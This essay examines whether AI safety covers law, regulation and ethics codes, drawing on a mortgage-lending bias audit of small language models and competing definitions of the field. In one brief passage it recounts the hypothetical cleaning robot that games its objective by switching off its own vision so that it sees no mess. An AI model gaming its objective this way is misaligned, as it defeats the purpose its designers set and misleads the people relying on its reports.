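# Whether AI Safety Includes Law, Regulation and National Ethics Codes

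## The question and the terms it turns on

AI safety is the field that aims to stop artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. The name came into wide use around 2015, and the field still has no agreed boundary. Some people in the field use the name only for technical research on AI systems, while others include the study and design of laws, regulations and ethics codes. Much of the disagreement is about what the name means, but the definition can affect who gets research money and seats on government advisory boards.

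A loan decision makes a simple test case. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) asked four small language models to decide real US mortgage applications. They submitted each application twice with the same income, debts and loan amount, once with data from a neighbourhood with a large minority population and once with data from a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. Llama-3.1-8B showed the widest gap, denying 54.7% of applications from majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 34.0% of the same applications with the neighbourhood switched. No lender took part, and the larger models a bank would be more likely to buy may behave differently. If a bank did use such a model and turned someone down because of it, four responses would be possible.

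The bank's engineers could change the model or the input they give it. Agarwal and colleagues tried the easiest change, which was to add an instruction. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to disregard neighbourhood data cut its average gap from 12.0 percentage points to 5.6, but the same instruction slightly widened the gap for Qwen2.5-7B. None of the instructions narrowed the gap for all four models. Deleting the neighbourhood fields would have closed the gap in this test, because nothing else differed between the two versions, but real loan files contain other details that carry the same information.

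The bank could also leave the model unchanged and adopt a company rule, such as requiring a loan officer to review every denial. An industry body could publish an ethics code with a principle of fair lending. Or a legislature could pass a law against discriminatory lending, with penalties for banks that break it.

In practice one response can lead to another. In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest Operations paid $2.5 million to settle a case in Massachusetts. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the state alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups. It also alleged that one model scored applicants partly on the average default rate at their college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. The state brought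 these allegations under its Consumer Protection Act and the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the National Law Review reported. Earnest agreed to drop the college variable, write policies for its use of AI and report regularly to the state. A law with penalties thus led to both a company rule and a change to a model. The announcement was made on the day of the settlement, so it could not show whether lending then became fairer.

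Which of the four responses counts as AI safety depends on two choices that people often make without noticing and on a few terms that they use loosely.

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | Research on AI systems themselves, such as work on robustness, interpretability, alignment and evaluation | Sending a lending model paired applications to measure its bias |
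| Alignment | Making an AI system pursue the aims, or follow the rules, that people have set for it | Training a lending model to ignore an applicant's neighbourhood |
| AI governance | The rules, institutions and practices that steer how people develop and use AI | A bank committee that must approve each new lending model |
| Regulation | Binding rules that a public authority makes and enforces, with penalties or by other means | The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bars US lenders from discriminating |
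| Ethics code | A published set of principles for AI, usually without legal force | The Asilomar principles of 2017, which ask developers not to cut corners on safety |
| Technical standard | A detailed specification for building or testing a system, which a law may refer to | A document that fixes the data, the statistic and the pass mark for a bias test |

Regulation is one part of AI governance, which also covers what companies and professional bodies do of their own accord.

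An aligned system can still do harm, depending on whose intentions it follows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) treats alignment as the activity of creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a system's tendency to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, and adds that these may be the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. If a bank wanted to avoid minority neighbourhoods, a model that did so faithfully would be aligned with the bank but at odds with the law.

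The same glossary defines the safety of an AI system as the property of being unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. AI safety is a field of work rather than a property of a system, so the definition does not settle who is in the field. It helps explain why law seems foreign to some engineers. A regulator who forbids a bank to use a biased model stops the harm without making the model any less biased.

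### Three questions that people run together

Whether regulation helps make AI safe is a question about cause and effect, which evidence can at least partly answer. The answer may differ from one law to the next. *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical needs of AI governance, warns that badly designed rules on registration, disclosure or approval before sale could burden research without making products safe.

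Does research on regulation belong to the field of AI safety? This is a question about how to classify research, and counting prevented accidents won't settle it alone. A doctor can agree that clean-water laws saved more lives than surgery did and still not regard the study of those laws as medicine. Similarly, someone can believe that AI regulation works and that the world needs more of it, but still think that a law professor who studies it belongs to another field.

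One question is whether making law is itself safety work. It concerns legislators, officials and campaigners, most of whom do no research. Someone might welcome legal scholars into the field and still think that a minister who signs a regulation is doing politics rather than safety work.

People often believe that policy can make AI safer but still define AI safety as a technical field. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, for example, had to define AI safety research in order to count papers. Its definition includes some interventions related to AI governance, but ETO considers public policy research "less likely" to qualify, even when it discusses safety. ETO's reason is that such research generally tries to shape other people's incentives to build safer systems, while safety research deals directly with how to build and deploy them. This reasoning implies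 that policy can make AI safer, but it classifies research by how directly it bears on the system.

Casper and Mindermann also see a need for policy, writing that scientific progress "must be matched by robust standards and policy frameworks" and that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents if developers had had stronger incentives to use them. Yet they limit their document to technical AI safety research and explicitly exclude AI policy research. This is weaker evidence of a boundary between AI safety and policy than ETO's definition, because a document can leave out a subject for reasons of length or expertise, and the word "technical" suggests that some AI safety research is not technical.

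Most definitions of AI safety are definitions of research, so the literature offers less guidance on lawmaking itself. Even the broad harm-reduction definition, proposed by Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) in *What Is AI Safety?*, covers only research projects, which belong to AI safety if and only if they aim to prevent or reduce harm from AI. It does not cover a vote in parliament. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include proposals for licensing AI models in the field, but their definition leaves open whether the official who issues the licences is also doing AI safety.

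### Two axes: which harms, and which means

The dispute rests on two choices. The scope of harms is which harms count as safety harms. The narrowest version includes only human extinction or other catastrophes, while the widest also includes bias, loss of privacy and economic harm. The scope of means is which methods count as safety work, from engineering alone to law and ethics codes as well. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a tendency to narrow both scopes. Some researchers reserve the field for catastrophic risks from future systems, and some treat it as a branch of safety engineering.

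The two choices are independent, which gives four kinds of project.

| | Technical means | Non-technical means |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic harms** | Testing whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon | A treaty limiting the training of the most powerful models |
| **Other harms, such as bias, privacy loss and economic harm** | Auditing a lending model for bias and correcting it | A law that penalises lenders for using discriminatory models |

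Everyone in the dispute counts the biological weapons test as AI safety. Someone who counts nothing else must exclude all four responses to the unfair loan, even the repair of the model. If engineering against any harm counts, the repair is included, but the company rule, the ethics code and the law are not. Someone who accepts any means, but only against catastrophe, would include the treaty and exclude all the work on loans. Including all four responses requires a broad view of both harms and means. ETO's definition falls mostly in the left-hand column and extends to the lower row. It ordinarily includes unwanted bias. It treats illegal racial discrimination by a credit-scoring system as a failure of the system, on the assumption that the designers do not intend it.

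Arguments go wrong when a complaint about harms gets an answer about means, or the reverse. *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, makes both kinds of complaint. Its complaint about harms is that AI companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. Its complaint about means is that the prevailing technical agenda is inadequate, and it asks for a sociotechnical approach, one that studies AI together with the people and institutions around it. A company could fully meet the first complaint by hiring engineers to remove bias and still not address the second.

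Some work does not fit neatly into the table. Casper and Mindermann list hardware mechanisms that would let a company or state prove that it is keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets. Building these mechanisms is engineering, but their purpose is to make an agreement enforceable. Such work is usually called technical AI governance.

The mortgage audit shows another way in which legal and technical questions overlap. When Agarwal and colleagues instructed Qwen2.5-7B to comply with fair-lending law, the model gave vaguer reasons for denying applicants from minority neighbourhoods. It listed "Other" among its reasons in 68.1% of denials for majority-Black neighbourhoods in Illinois, compared with 41.7% when the same applications carried White-neighbourhood data. Without the instruction, the figures were 61.1% and 46.2%. US rules require lenders to state specific reasons for a denial,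 and an engineer who did not know this could easily have missed the problem. The result needs to be replicated because the researchers did not use the prompt format Qwen was trained on, which may have changed how it responded to instructions.

### Where the dispute came from

The technical reading of the name owes much to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which set out a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. The paper sorted accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. Its designer might write down the wrong objective, so that the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean, or switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess. The objective might be right but take too much time or effort to check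 often. Or the robot might have the right objective and learn badly, for example by trying a wet mop on an electrical outlet. The paper proposed five research problems that a machine learning laboratory could start on at once, and suggested experiments for each.

Amodei and colleagues wrote that they "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy", but they focused on accidents as another class of problem. Near the end, a list headed "Related Problems in Safety" gives fairness and policy a line each. Both camps can cite that heading, since it places policy within safety but outside the paper's own agenda. By policy they meant predicting and responding to the economic and social consequences of machine learning, which is rather different from today's proposals.

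The distinction between accidents and the related problems was unclear from the start. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* broadly describes an accident as a case where a designer has one objective in mind and the system produces harmful and unexpected results. By that description, a bank that wants fair decisions from a system and gets unfair ones has had an accident. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) examined this weakness by taking three of the original paper's problems, finding a real case that fitted the definition of each, and looking for the parts of each case that the technical categories did not adequately address.

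Policy work developed alongside the technical agenda, with its own specialists and literature. In November 2023, *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023) described a community that had "come into its own", drawing on many disciplines to analyse the problems of advanced AI, map the options for governing it and make concrete proposals. Maas gave this community its own name, but two years later Harding and Kirk-Giannini listed governance proposals as a growing part of AI safety itself.

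### What turns on the label

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundaries of a discipline affect what its members read, whom they work with and which research they take seriously. Outside the university, boundaries also influence who is regarded as an expert. These effects grow as a field acquires journals, conferences and funding bodies. AI safety is still young in this respect. ETO found no authoritative journal for it and no single category for it in the leading research repositories.

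Funding for AI safety has arrived faster than journals on the subject. *AI safety on whose terms?* cites the £100 million that the British government put into a taskforce on large AI models in 2023, and heavy spending by AI companies. Statements of what AI safety includes can influence where such money goes. Casper and Mindermann hope that their priorities will inform research funding, and a funder who treated their list as a complete guide to AI safety would find no policy research on it.

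The British taskforce also set off an argument about expertise. In its first progress report, it announced that it was hiring technical AI experts "at start-up speed" and had an advisory board drawn from AI research and national security. Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, replied that engineers alone had a poor record. Car designers who tested seatbelts on dummies of average male build produced cars that killed women at much higher rates, and pulse oximeters missed dangerously low oxygen levels in darker-skinned patients during the Covid pandemic. Vallor and Luger direct a publicly funded interdisciplinary programme of the kind they recommend, so they had a stake in the outcome, but that does not weaken the examples.

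*Position* calls for more technical expertise inside governing institutions, which sounds like the opposite demand. It argues that officials cannot write or enforce good rules without that expertise. A government short of AI engineers had reason to hire some quickly. Vallor and Luger's complaint is stronger against the advisory board, which needed more than engineering knowledge to choose which risks to put first.

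## The argument for defining AI safety by harm reduction

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argued for a wide definition of AI safety in *Philosophical Studies* in June 2025. They count a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm comes from developing systems or deploying them. The definition therefore covers harm that occurs before anyone uses a system, such as the energy used to train it or the treatment of the workers who process its data. Because the definition depends on aims, a proposal for a licensing law counts even if the law would achieve nothing, but a faster chip that happens to cut energy use does not count if its designers only wanted speed. The definition doesn't restrict methods, so both legal arguments and experiments can qualify.

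Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect many AI safety researchers to agree with this if asked. Their argument matters only if people in the field don't act on this view, so it begins with evidence that they don't.

### What people say, and how they use the term

The philosopher Sally Haslanger distinguishes a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they are applying, from its operative concept, which determines how they use the word in practice. For example, a bank's staff might say that "creditworthy" means likely to repay, but approve anyone with a salaried job. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that AI safety researchers profess a concept close to the harm-reduction definition but apply a narrower one.

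Their evidence for the professed concept is weaker than they suggest. They quote four descriptions of the field, and only Wikipedia's, which covers "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences", closely matches their own. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls AI safety "an area of machine learning research", which leaves out law. The US AI Safety Institute described its purpose in terms of the risks of advanced AI, and Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents resulting from poor design.

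The UK Government gave a better example in its introduction to the 2023 AI Safety Summit. It wrote that AI safety is "best considered as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", and said in the same document that the summit would focus on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. A summit may need a narrower agenda than a field does, though.

As evidence of how the concept is used in practice, Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite a 2024 study of the AI safety community, which found its members generally "interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events". They also cite mission statements and introductory essays that start from the idea of machines more intelligent than people. Much of this evidence again comes from people describing the field rather than deciding what to include in it.

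*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of anti-Blackness and AI safety, records such a decision. It used language models to classify research, which required a definition of safety. The definition covered work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Work on social bias in language models went under ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a problem of frontier safety. The study calls this "the definition that now governs what counts as safety", and leaves open whether research on race belongs there. This is one team's reading of the field, not a survey, but it suggests that the narrow concept remained in use after the 2025 argument against it.

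### Two purposes and two rivals

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety the field should adopt, a task philosophers call conceptual engineering because it aims to improve a concept as well as describe it. They argue that the concept should serve two purposes: explaining what makes the field's central research programmes parts of one field, and helping to reduce the harm that AI systems cause. The first purpose keeps the concept tied to the existing field. The second is practical, because a definition affects harm indirectly by influencing which projects get priority and which experts politicians consult.

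One rival definition limits AI safety to catastrophic harm from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and that its methods have no special connection with catastrophe. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained such material, so a catastrophe-only definition would separate two problems with the same cause. Researchers writing in Tech Policy Press found that only a very small fraction of published AI safety papers dealt explicitly with extinction risk, which suggests that the definition would exclude much of the field's published work. A defender could answer that many of those papers help prevent a later catastrophe without mentioning it.

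The other rival definition treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that finds hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely they are and recommends ways to reduce the risk. On this view, work belongs to AI safety only to the extent that it applies safety engineering's methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find this view in a 2023 proposal by Weidinger and colleagues for evaluating generative AI. A weaker version, which holds only that both fields try to prevent harm, would add nothing to the harm-reduction definition.

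An engineering-only definition leaves out philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, as well as proposals to license models by training compute. Under such a scheme, a developer would need official permission to train a model with more than a set amount of computation. Someone has to work out where to put the threshold, who grants the licence and what happens to a company that trains without one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that these questions do not call for methods recognisable as engineering, yet the people who work on them are trying to prevent harm from AI.

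They may have defined safety engineering too narrowly. By their own account, it studies both systems and the environments in which people build and use them. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* describes a long history of social analysis within the discipline. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a 2025 critique of training models on human feedback, draws on system safety and calls for "organisational and institutional interventions" alongside technical ones. A safety engineer who asked what would keep an untested model off the market could well propose licensing. The objection is stronger against ETO's definition, which makes policy research less likely to qualify.

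*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes an argument for the engineering-only view that Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not consider. It applies the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's critique of the car industry to AI. Car makers used to promote the "three E's" of engineering, education and enforcement, which drew attention away from how vehicle design caused harm. The paper therefore defines safety as engineering effort and warns against confusing it with "responsible use" or "risk management". But it takes a wide view of harms and argues that the field should concentrate on those that marginalised communities suffer now.

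The worry about excuses is partly justified, because if user training counts as AI safety, a company can offer training in place of a better model. The worry applies less to regulation, because a law can require the better model. *Unsafe at any AUC* itself accepts that controls against failure may come from outside the model.

Of the two purposes, the case for including regulation depends mostly on the practical one of reducing harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's main example of central work that engineering methods cannot handle is the theory of power-seeking agents. This example shows that the field already contains non-engineering research, but not that governance belongs at the centre, and they describe governance proposals as something the field "increasingly" includes. A critic could accept the theory as AI safety and still regard the licensing proposal as a recent addition from another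 discipline.

### Three imagined research communities

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that their definition would reduce harm. They compare three ways of organising AI safety research. A community that uses the harm-reduction definition ranks projects by how much they are expected to reduce harm from AI, and governments consult people according to how much they know about reducing that harm. A catastrophe-only community does the same, but only for catastrophic harms from future systems. An engineering-only community considers every kind of harm but prioritises only engineering methods, and governments consult only engineers.

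Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the catastrophe-only community to do worse even at some of its own work, because some catastrophic risks are larger versions of familiar ones. The fear that AI could permanently disempower citizens by undermining democracy, for instance, extends existing research on misinformation, but the people who know that research would have no standing in this community. To justify any experiment on a current model, its members would also need the extra premise that the lesson will carry over to future models. If two teams ran similar experiments, only the team that supplied this premise would count as doing AI safety, and in practice that would be the team that already believed in the catastrophe-only definition. Companies could also advertise their work on distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation, a practice known as safety-washing.

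The engineering-only community would give low priority to theoretical and social research, however useful. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that traditional safety engineering has no precedent for harm from AI agents that act on their own. In the loan case, a government that relied on this community to help prevent unfair denials would hear from the people who audit models, but not from the lawyers who know that US lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal.

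Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude from these comparisons that any way of choosing projects and experts other than by their contribution to reducing harm is likely to reduce harm less.

### What the definition does with regulation

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that their definition does not cover every moral or political question about AI. They give several examples of research that it excludes, and their reasoning can also be used to classify research on lending and licensing rules, as follows.

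| Research project | In the field? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How to write a licensing law that keeps dangerous models off the market | Yes | It aims to prevent harm |
| Whether the Massachusetts settlement made Earnest's lending fairer, so that other states can copy what worked | Yes | It aims to reduce discrimination |
| Whether an unelected agency has the right to decide who may train a large model | No | It concerns legitimacy |
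| What a lender owes to people whom its model has already turned down unfairly | No | It concerns justice for past harm |
| Whether applicants deserve an explanation even if it changes nothing | No | It values transparency for its own sake |
| How AI could give citizens new forms of political representation | No | It seeks a benefit |

In these cases, the researcher's aim determines whether a study is AI safety research, so two studies of the same statute can be classified differently. A lawyer who studies the American rule on reasons for denial because vague reasons make discrimination hard to detect is doing AI safety research, but a colleague who studies it because people have a right to understand decisions about their lives is not. Many legal scholars would give both reasons, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow a project to belong to more than one discipline. Research on liability would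 often qualify in this way, since damages both compensate people for past harm and give companies a reason to avoid causing more.

The definition is less clear about power. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that research on the concentration of power and resources in private hands clearly belongs to AI safety, but a few pages later they say that much work on power and legitimacy falls outside it, because its questions do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. A study of whether a licensing scheme would entrench the largest AI companies could fall inside or outside AI safety, depending on what counts as harm, which is disputed. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) describes pressure from governments and researchers to extend the older idea of physical harm to people, property and the environment to cover the ways AI systems reproduce systemic harms.

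Harding and Kirk-Giannini say in a footnote that AI safety research usually assumes that some outcome is harmful and that people can measure it, and that work challenging those assumptions often falls outside the field. This creates a further difficulty for lawyers, because fair-lending law depends on such work. Someone has to decide which gaps in approval rates are wrongful before anyone can regulate them. On this account, a scholar who proposes a penalty for discriminatory models does AI safety research, while one who asks what makes a model discriminatory may not.

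Lawmaking itself remains unclassified, since a statute is not a research project. In the three imagined communities, politicians appear only as the people who consult experts. A small change of wording would include them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar definition but describes AI safety as an "endeavor dedicated to preventing or mitigating harms from AI systems", which covers a vote on a licensing bill. Yu and colleagues did not word it that way to include lawmaking, because they needed a definition only to select tests of AI models for a review.

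### How well the argument holds

The comparison between the three communities nearly assumes its result. Suppose a funder can choose from a list of projects, R, and S is a shorter list drawn from it. For any fixed budget, the best selection from R will reduce at least as much harm as the best selection from S, because every selection from S is also available from R. This is true of any goal and any such pair of lists, so it isn't specific to AI.

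The wide community's advantage comes from the stipulation that it ranks projects correctly. The harm-reduction definition determines which projects belong to the field, but not how to rank them. A real community could adopt the definition and then fund whatever was in the news, while a catastrophe-only community chose carefully from its shorter list. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could reply that an arbitrary exclusion is still a disadvantage, even for a community that makes mistakes. That is reasonable, but much weaker than the claim that any other arrangement is likely to do worse.

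Ranking by expected harm is also hard in practice. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, and found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished more severe harms from less severe ones, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their severity grades.

Yu and colleagues also showed that raw scores can mislead. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, which suggests it is nearly as safe on both. After they allowed for how often users make such requests, the estimated exposure was about one query in 100,000 for self-harm and seven in 100,000 for hate. That calculation compares two kinds of output from one model and ignores severity, so a funder would need far more information to choose between an interpretability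 project and research on a licensing law.

Another objection is that other fields can also reduce the harm AI causes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini aim to reduce that harm overall, but they compare only what one field achieves. If AI safety researchers ignored unfair loans, fair-lending lawyers and AI ethics researchers could still deal with them, perhaps better than a merged field would. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could cause human extinction, made this point to Albergotti (2024) in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*. He wanted separate names for the projects of "having AIs not kill everyone" and making banks' AI systems lend fairly, because the problems are different.

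Harding and Kirk-Giannini would not accept that division even with new names, because they say their argument applies to any separate discipline for existential risks. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences and in the same journals, and they think AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams.

This advice seems sound where the problems share a cause or a method. People who filter hate speech out of training data should talk to people who filter out bomb instructions. A biologist who tests whether a model could help make a weapon has much less to gain from a specialist in mortgage law. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not compare merged and separate teams, so it is unknown how large the benefit would be or how much specialisation would be lost.

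They do answer the worry that a wider field would neglect catastrophe. In the wide community, they say, work on catastrophic harm would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it reduced more harm than other work. If it didn't, the catastrophe-only community would have been the less safe one all along. They suspect that work on catastrophic harm would not come first.

The reply succeeds if the community judges expected harm accurately, but the people who raise the worry doubt that real funders do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give this doubt some support by observing that technical work on existing systems is much easier to carry out and assess. Funders tend to like work they can assess, so a field without any protected place for work on speculative risks might underfund it even if everyone in the field sincerely wanted to reduce harm.

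Few published responses to the argument appear to exist, and more of them borrow from it than dispute it. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence: Approaches to Safety*, also define the field by the mitigation of harm. Their abstract lists mostly technical directions, including interpretability and the supervision of systems more capable than their designers. They chose topics that philosophers can contribute to, so the list may not represent the whole field, but it shows that a wide definition can coexist with a technical agenda.

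Fearnley and Habli (2025) come closest to a reply in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. They agree with Harding and Kirk-Giannini that disciplinary boundaries affect funding, expertise and regulation. They decline to defend a definition of their own, but suggest that some distinction between AI safety, AI ethics and AI governance may be worth keeping, even if it is imperfect. It could help people decide who is responsible for preventing a harm, who must answer for it afterwards, and which methods are suitable. For example, if a bank clearly divides duties between its engineers and compliance lawyers, it is harder for each to assume that the other has checked a model for discrimination.

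Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, had already questioned whether the field needs a single concept of safety. Wang describes safety as a boundary object, a term that lets different groups work together on a loose common understanding without agreeing on a definition. The White House's 2023 executive order on AI used the word for matters from civil rights to biosecurity, and people with quite different concerns could support the order. This is a fair account of how coalitions form, but it is less helpful to a funder who has to accept or reject an application from a legal scholar, because the funder must apply a definition, stated or not.

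### Earlier calls for a wider field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini present their conclusions as in line with earlier proposals to broaden AI safety, citing *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 *Science* article by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the social scientist Alondra Nelson. Lazar commented on a draft of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's paper, so the two papers are not fully independent. Lazar and Nelson argued that, without checks on digital technology, people who want money and influence can use it in ways that damage democracy, social justice and human rights. In a passage that Albergotti quotes, they wrote that the work of making advanced AI safe must therefore include "mitigating risks to those values".

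That sentence is about harms, and Nelson continued to focus on harms when Albergotti asked about the objection that the term had grown too broad. Nelson said that AI safety had always been defined broadly and that the British government had tried to narrow it. Nelson's examples of the broader American approach were young people's mental health, fraud against older consumers and the surveillance of workers.

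According to Data & Society, Lazar and Nelson's complaint about means was that the technical agenda could not answer questions about the accountability of AI companies and the governance of the technology. Stanford HAI (2024), reporting on a workshop that Lazar co-organised, records his view that work on safety should combine deep technical knowledge with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power relations. This would bring social scientists, and probably legal scholars, into the field, but it does not go as far as treating lawmaking as safety work.

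The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, made a similar call before the 2023 summit. In *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) asked the government for an "expansive definition of safety" covering four groups of harms. Accidental harms include car crashes and discrimination in sifting job applications. Misuse includes deliberate misinformation. Supply-chain harms include poor working conditions and environmental damage, and structural harms include the concentration of economic power.

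Davies and Birtwistle argued that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would in practice exclude every existing AI system from international governance. They also denied that attention to present harms must reduce attention to future ones, since testing before release and greater accountability for developers would help with both. Their answer to the worry about priorities is better than Harding and Kirk-Giannini's because it doesn't depend on ranking harms correctly. But it works only for measures that address both kinds of harm, and a lending audit, for example, does nothing to stop a biological attack.

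Davies and Birtwistle's article makes an important recommendation about law, that governments turn voluntary commitments into legal requirements with strong penalties. Their definition of safety, however, lists kinds of harm and leaves open whether the people who draft such requirements are doing AI safety.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing published just before the summit, went further on how to reduce harm. It took medicine, food, transport and energy as models for AI and described how public regulators keep products and services safe in each sector. On that model, regulation is an ordinary way of making a technology safe, and it would seem odd to limit AI safety to engineering.

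The same examples give less support to a wide view of harms. The institute wanted AI safety to be as broad as these regulators' concerns, but the regulators do not call all of those concerns safety. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority lists value for money, fair treatment of passengers and control of environmental damage as separate aims from high safety standards.

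## Arguments for a narrower definition

Engineers were defining safety decades before the term "AI safety" existed. In safety science, which developed in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, a safe system is usually one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. An unfair loan denial causes none of these harms, so this definition would not count it as a safety problem, even though it is wrong. People who want a narrower definition of AI safety can therefore appeal to an established profession with written standards.

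### What safety engineers mean by safety

One of those standards, IEC 61508, covers electronic systems that people rely on for protection, such as railway signals and the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. In a basic guide to the standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or damage to people's health. Damage to property or the environment counts only if it leads to harm to people, so this definition is a little narrower than the usual one.

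The guide's example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Lifting the cover cuts power to the motor and applies a brake. A hazard analysis determines what this protection must do, for example stop the blade within one second once the cover is 5 mm open. A risk assessment then determines how reliable the protection must be. That depends on how badly a failure could hurt the operator, from a bruise to a lost hand, and on how often someone lifts the cover.

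Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. In the simplest version, it is the expected amount of harm, which is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. *Definitions and Terminology* traces this idea to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre. Suppose the brake fails once in every 10,000 lifts. If the operator lifts the cover 20 times a day, the brake will fail about every 500 days on average. If the operator lifts it once a month, the brake will fail about every 830 years. The possible injury is the same, but the first machine carries roughly 600 times the risk.

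No calculation can show whether one failure in 500 days is acceptable. Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)* records that the standard defines tolerable risk by "the current values of society". Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, calls acceptability a social notion because it depends on who bears the risk and what they get in return, so the operator and the factory owner may well disagree. Habli wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, such as regulators, to take part in the decision. Even under the narrow definition, then, someone must have the authority to set a threshold, and in many industries that is a public body.

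Safety engineers also disagree about the definition. The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, considers this too low a bar because it means only that a car is not dangerous enough to recall. Koopman compares such a car to food that contains no poison but may still be unfit to eat. *Unsafe at any AUC* rejects the idea of acceptable risk, arguing that financial pressure can raise the threshold. It defines safety as the elimination of specified losses under all foreseen conditions.

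### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli use the safety-science definition as a baseline for measuring how far the meaning of "safety" has widened in discussions of AI. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that concepts of harm tend to expand in two directions. In the 1970s, for example, psychologists used "bullying" to mean repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The word later spread to new settings, such as offices and the internet, which Haslam calls horizontal creep. It also came to include milder behaviour, such as a single unintended slight, which he calls vertical creep.

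Fearnley and Habli find both kinds of expansion in AI safety. Horizontally, safety now covers systemic injustice, such as biased decisions on loan applications. Vertically, it has extended from severe psychological injury, such as trauma, to general emotional wellbeing. Some researchers now want safety tests for language models to include a mental health benchmark. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this to changes in the technology. A chatbot with millions of users might make some of them lonely, which was hardly possible for a control system that followed fixed rules in one older nuclear plant.

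Proponents of a narrower definition see two benefits. Risk assessments can cover the people and institutions around a model as well as its data and design. Developers also have to be clearer about what they mean by "safe" when they write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A bank that called its lending model safe, for example, would have to specify whether that covered discrimination, and against whom.

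Fearnley and Habli list costs of widening the definition, including feuding between factions, an overburdened discipline and a term too vague to guide anyone. They also cite a warning that mixing safety with other good qualities lets companies present a more capable model as a safer one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini made much the same accusation of safety-washing against the catastrophe-only definition, so this risk is not clearly a reason to prefer either definition. Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the widening is progress.

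Fearnley and Habli take their baseline from safety engineering, however, which limits what their comparison can show. *Alignment and safety part one* quotes a 2021 PhD thesis that described "AI safety" as, until recently, the most common name for technical work on reducing existential risk from AI. Albergotti gives a similar history. If this history is right, extinction was the field's original subject and bias was added later, whereas Fearnley and Habli treat both as additions. They acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly tracking a shift from safety in general to AI safety in particular. They have good evidence that people in AI use "safety" more broadly than safety engineers do, but much less evidence that "AI safety" has broadened beyond its own earlier definition.

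Extinction would consist of a very large number of deaths, so it is also odd to call it a new kind of harm. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value and meaning. Some scenarios do involve those losses, but the standard one would count as a safety failure by any engineer's definition.

The baseline would also remove work on malicious use, which supporters of a narrow field usually want to keep. Habli classes harm that someone causes maliciously as a security event, and harm that nobody intended as a safety accident. Testing whether a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon would therefore be security work.

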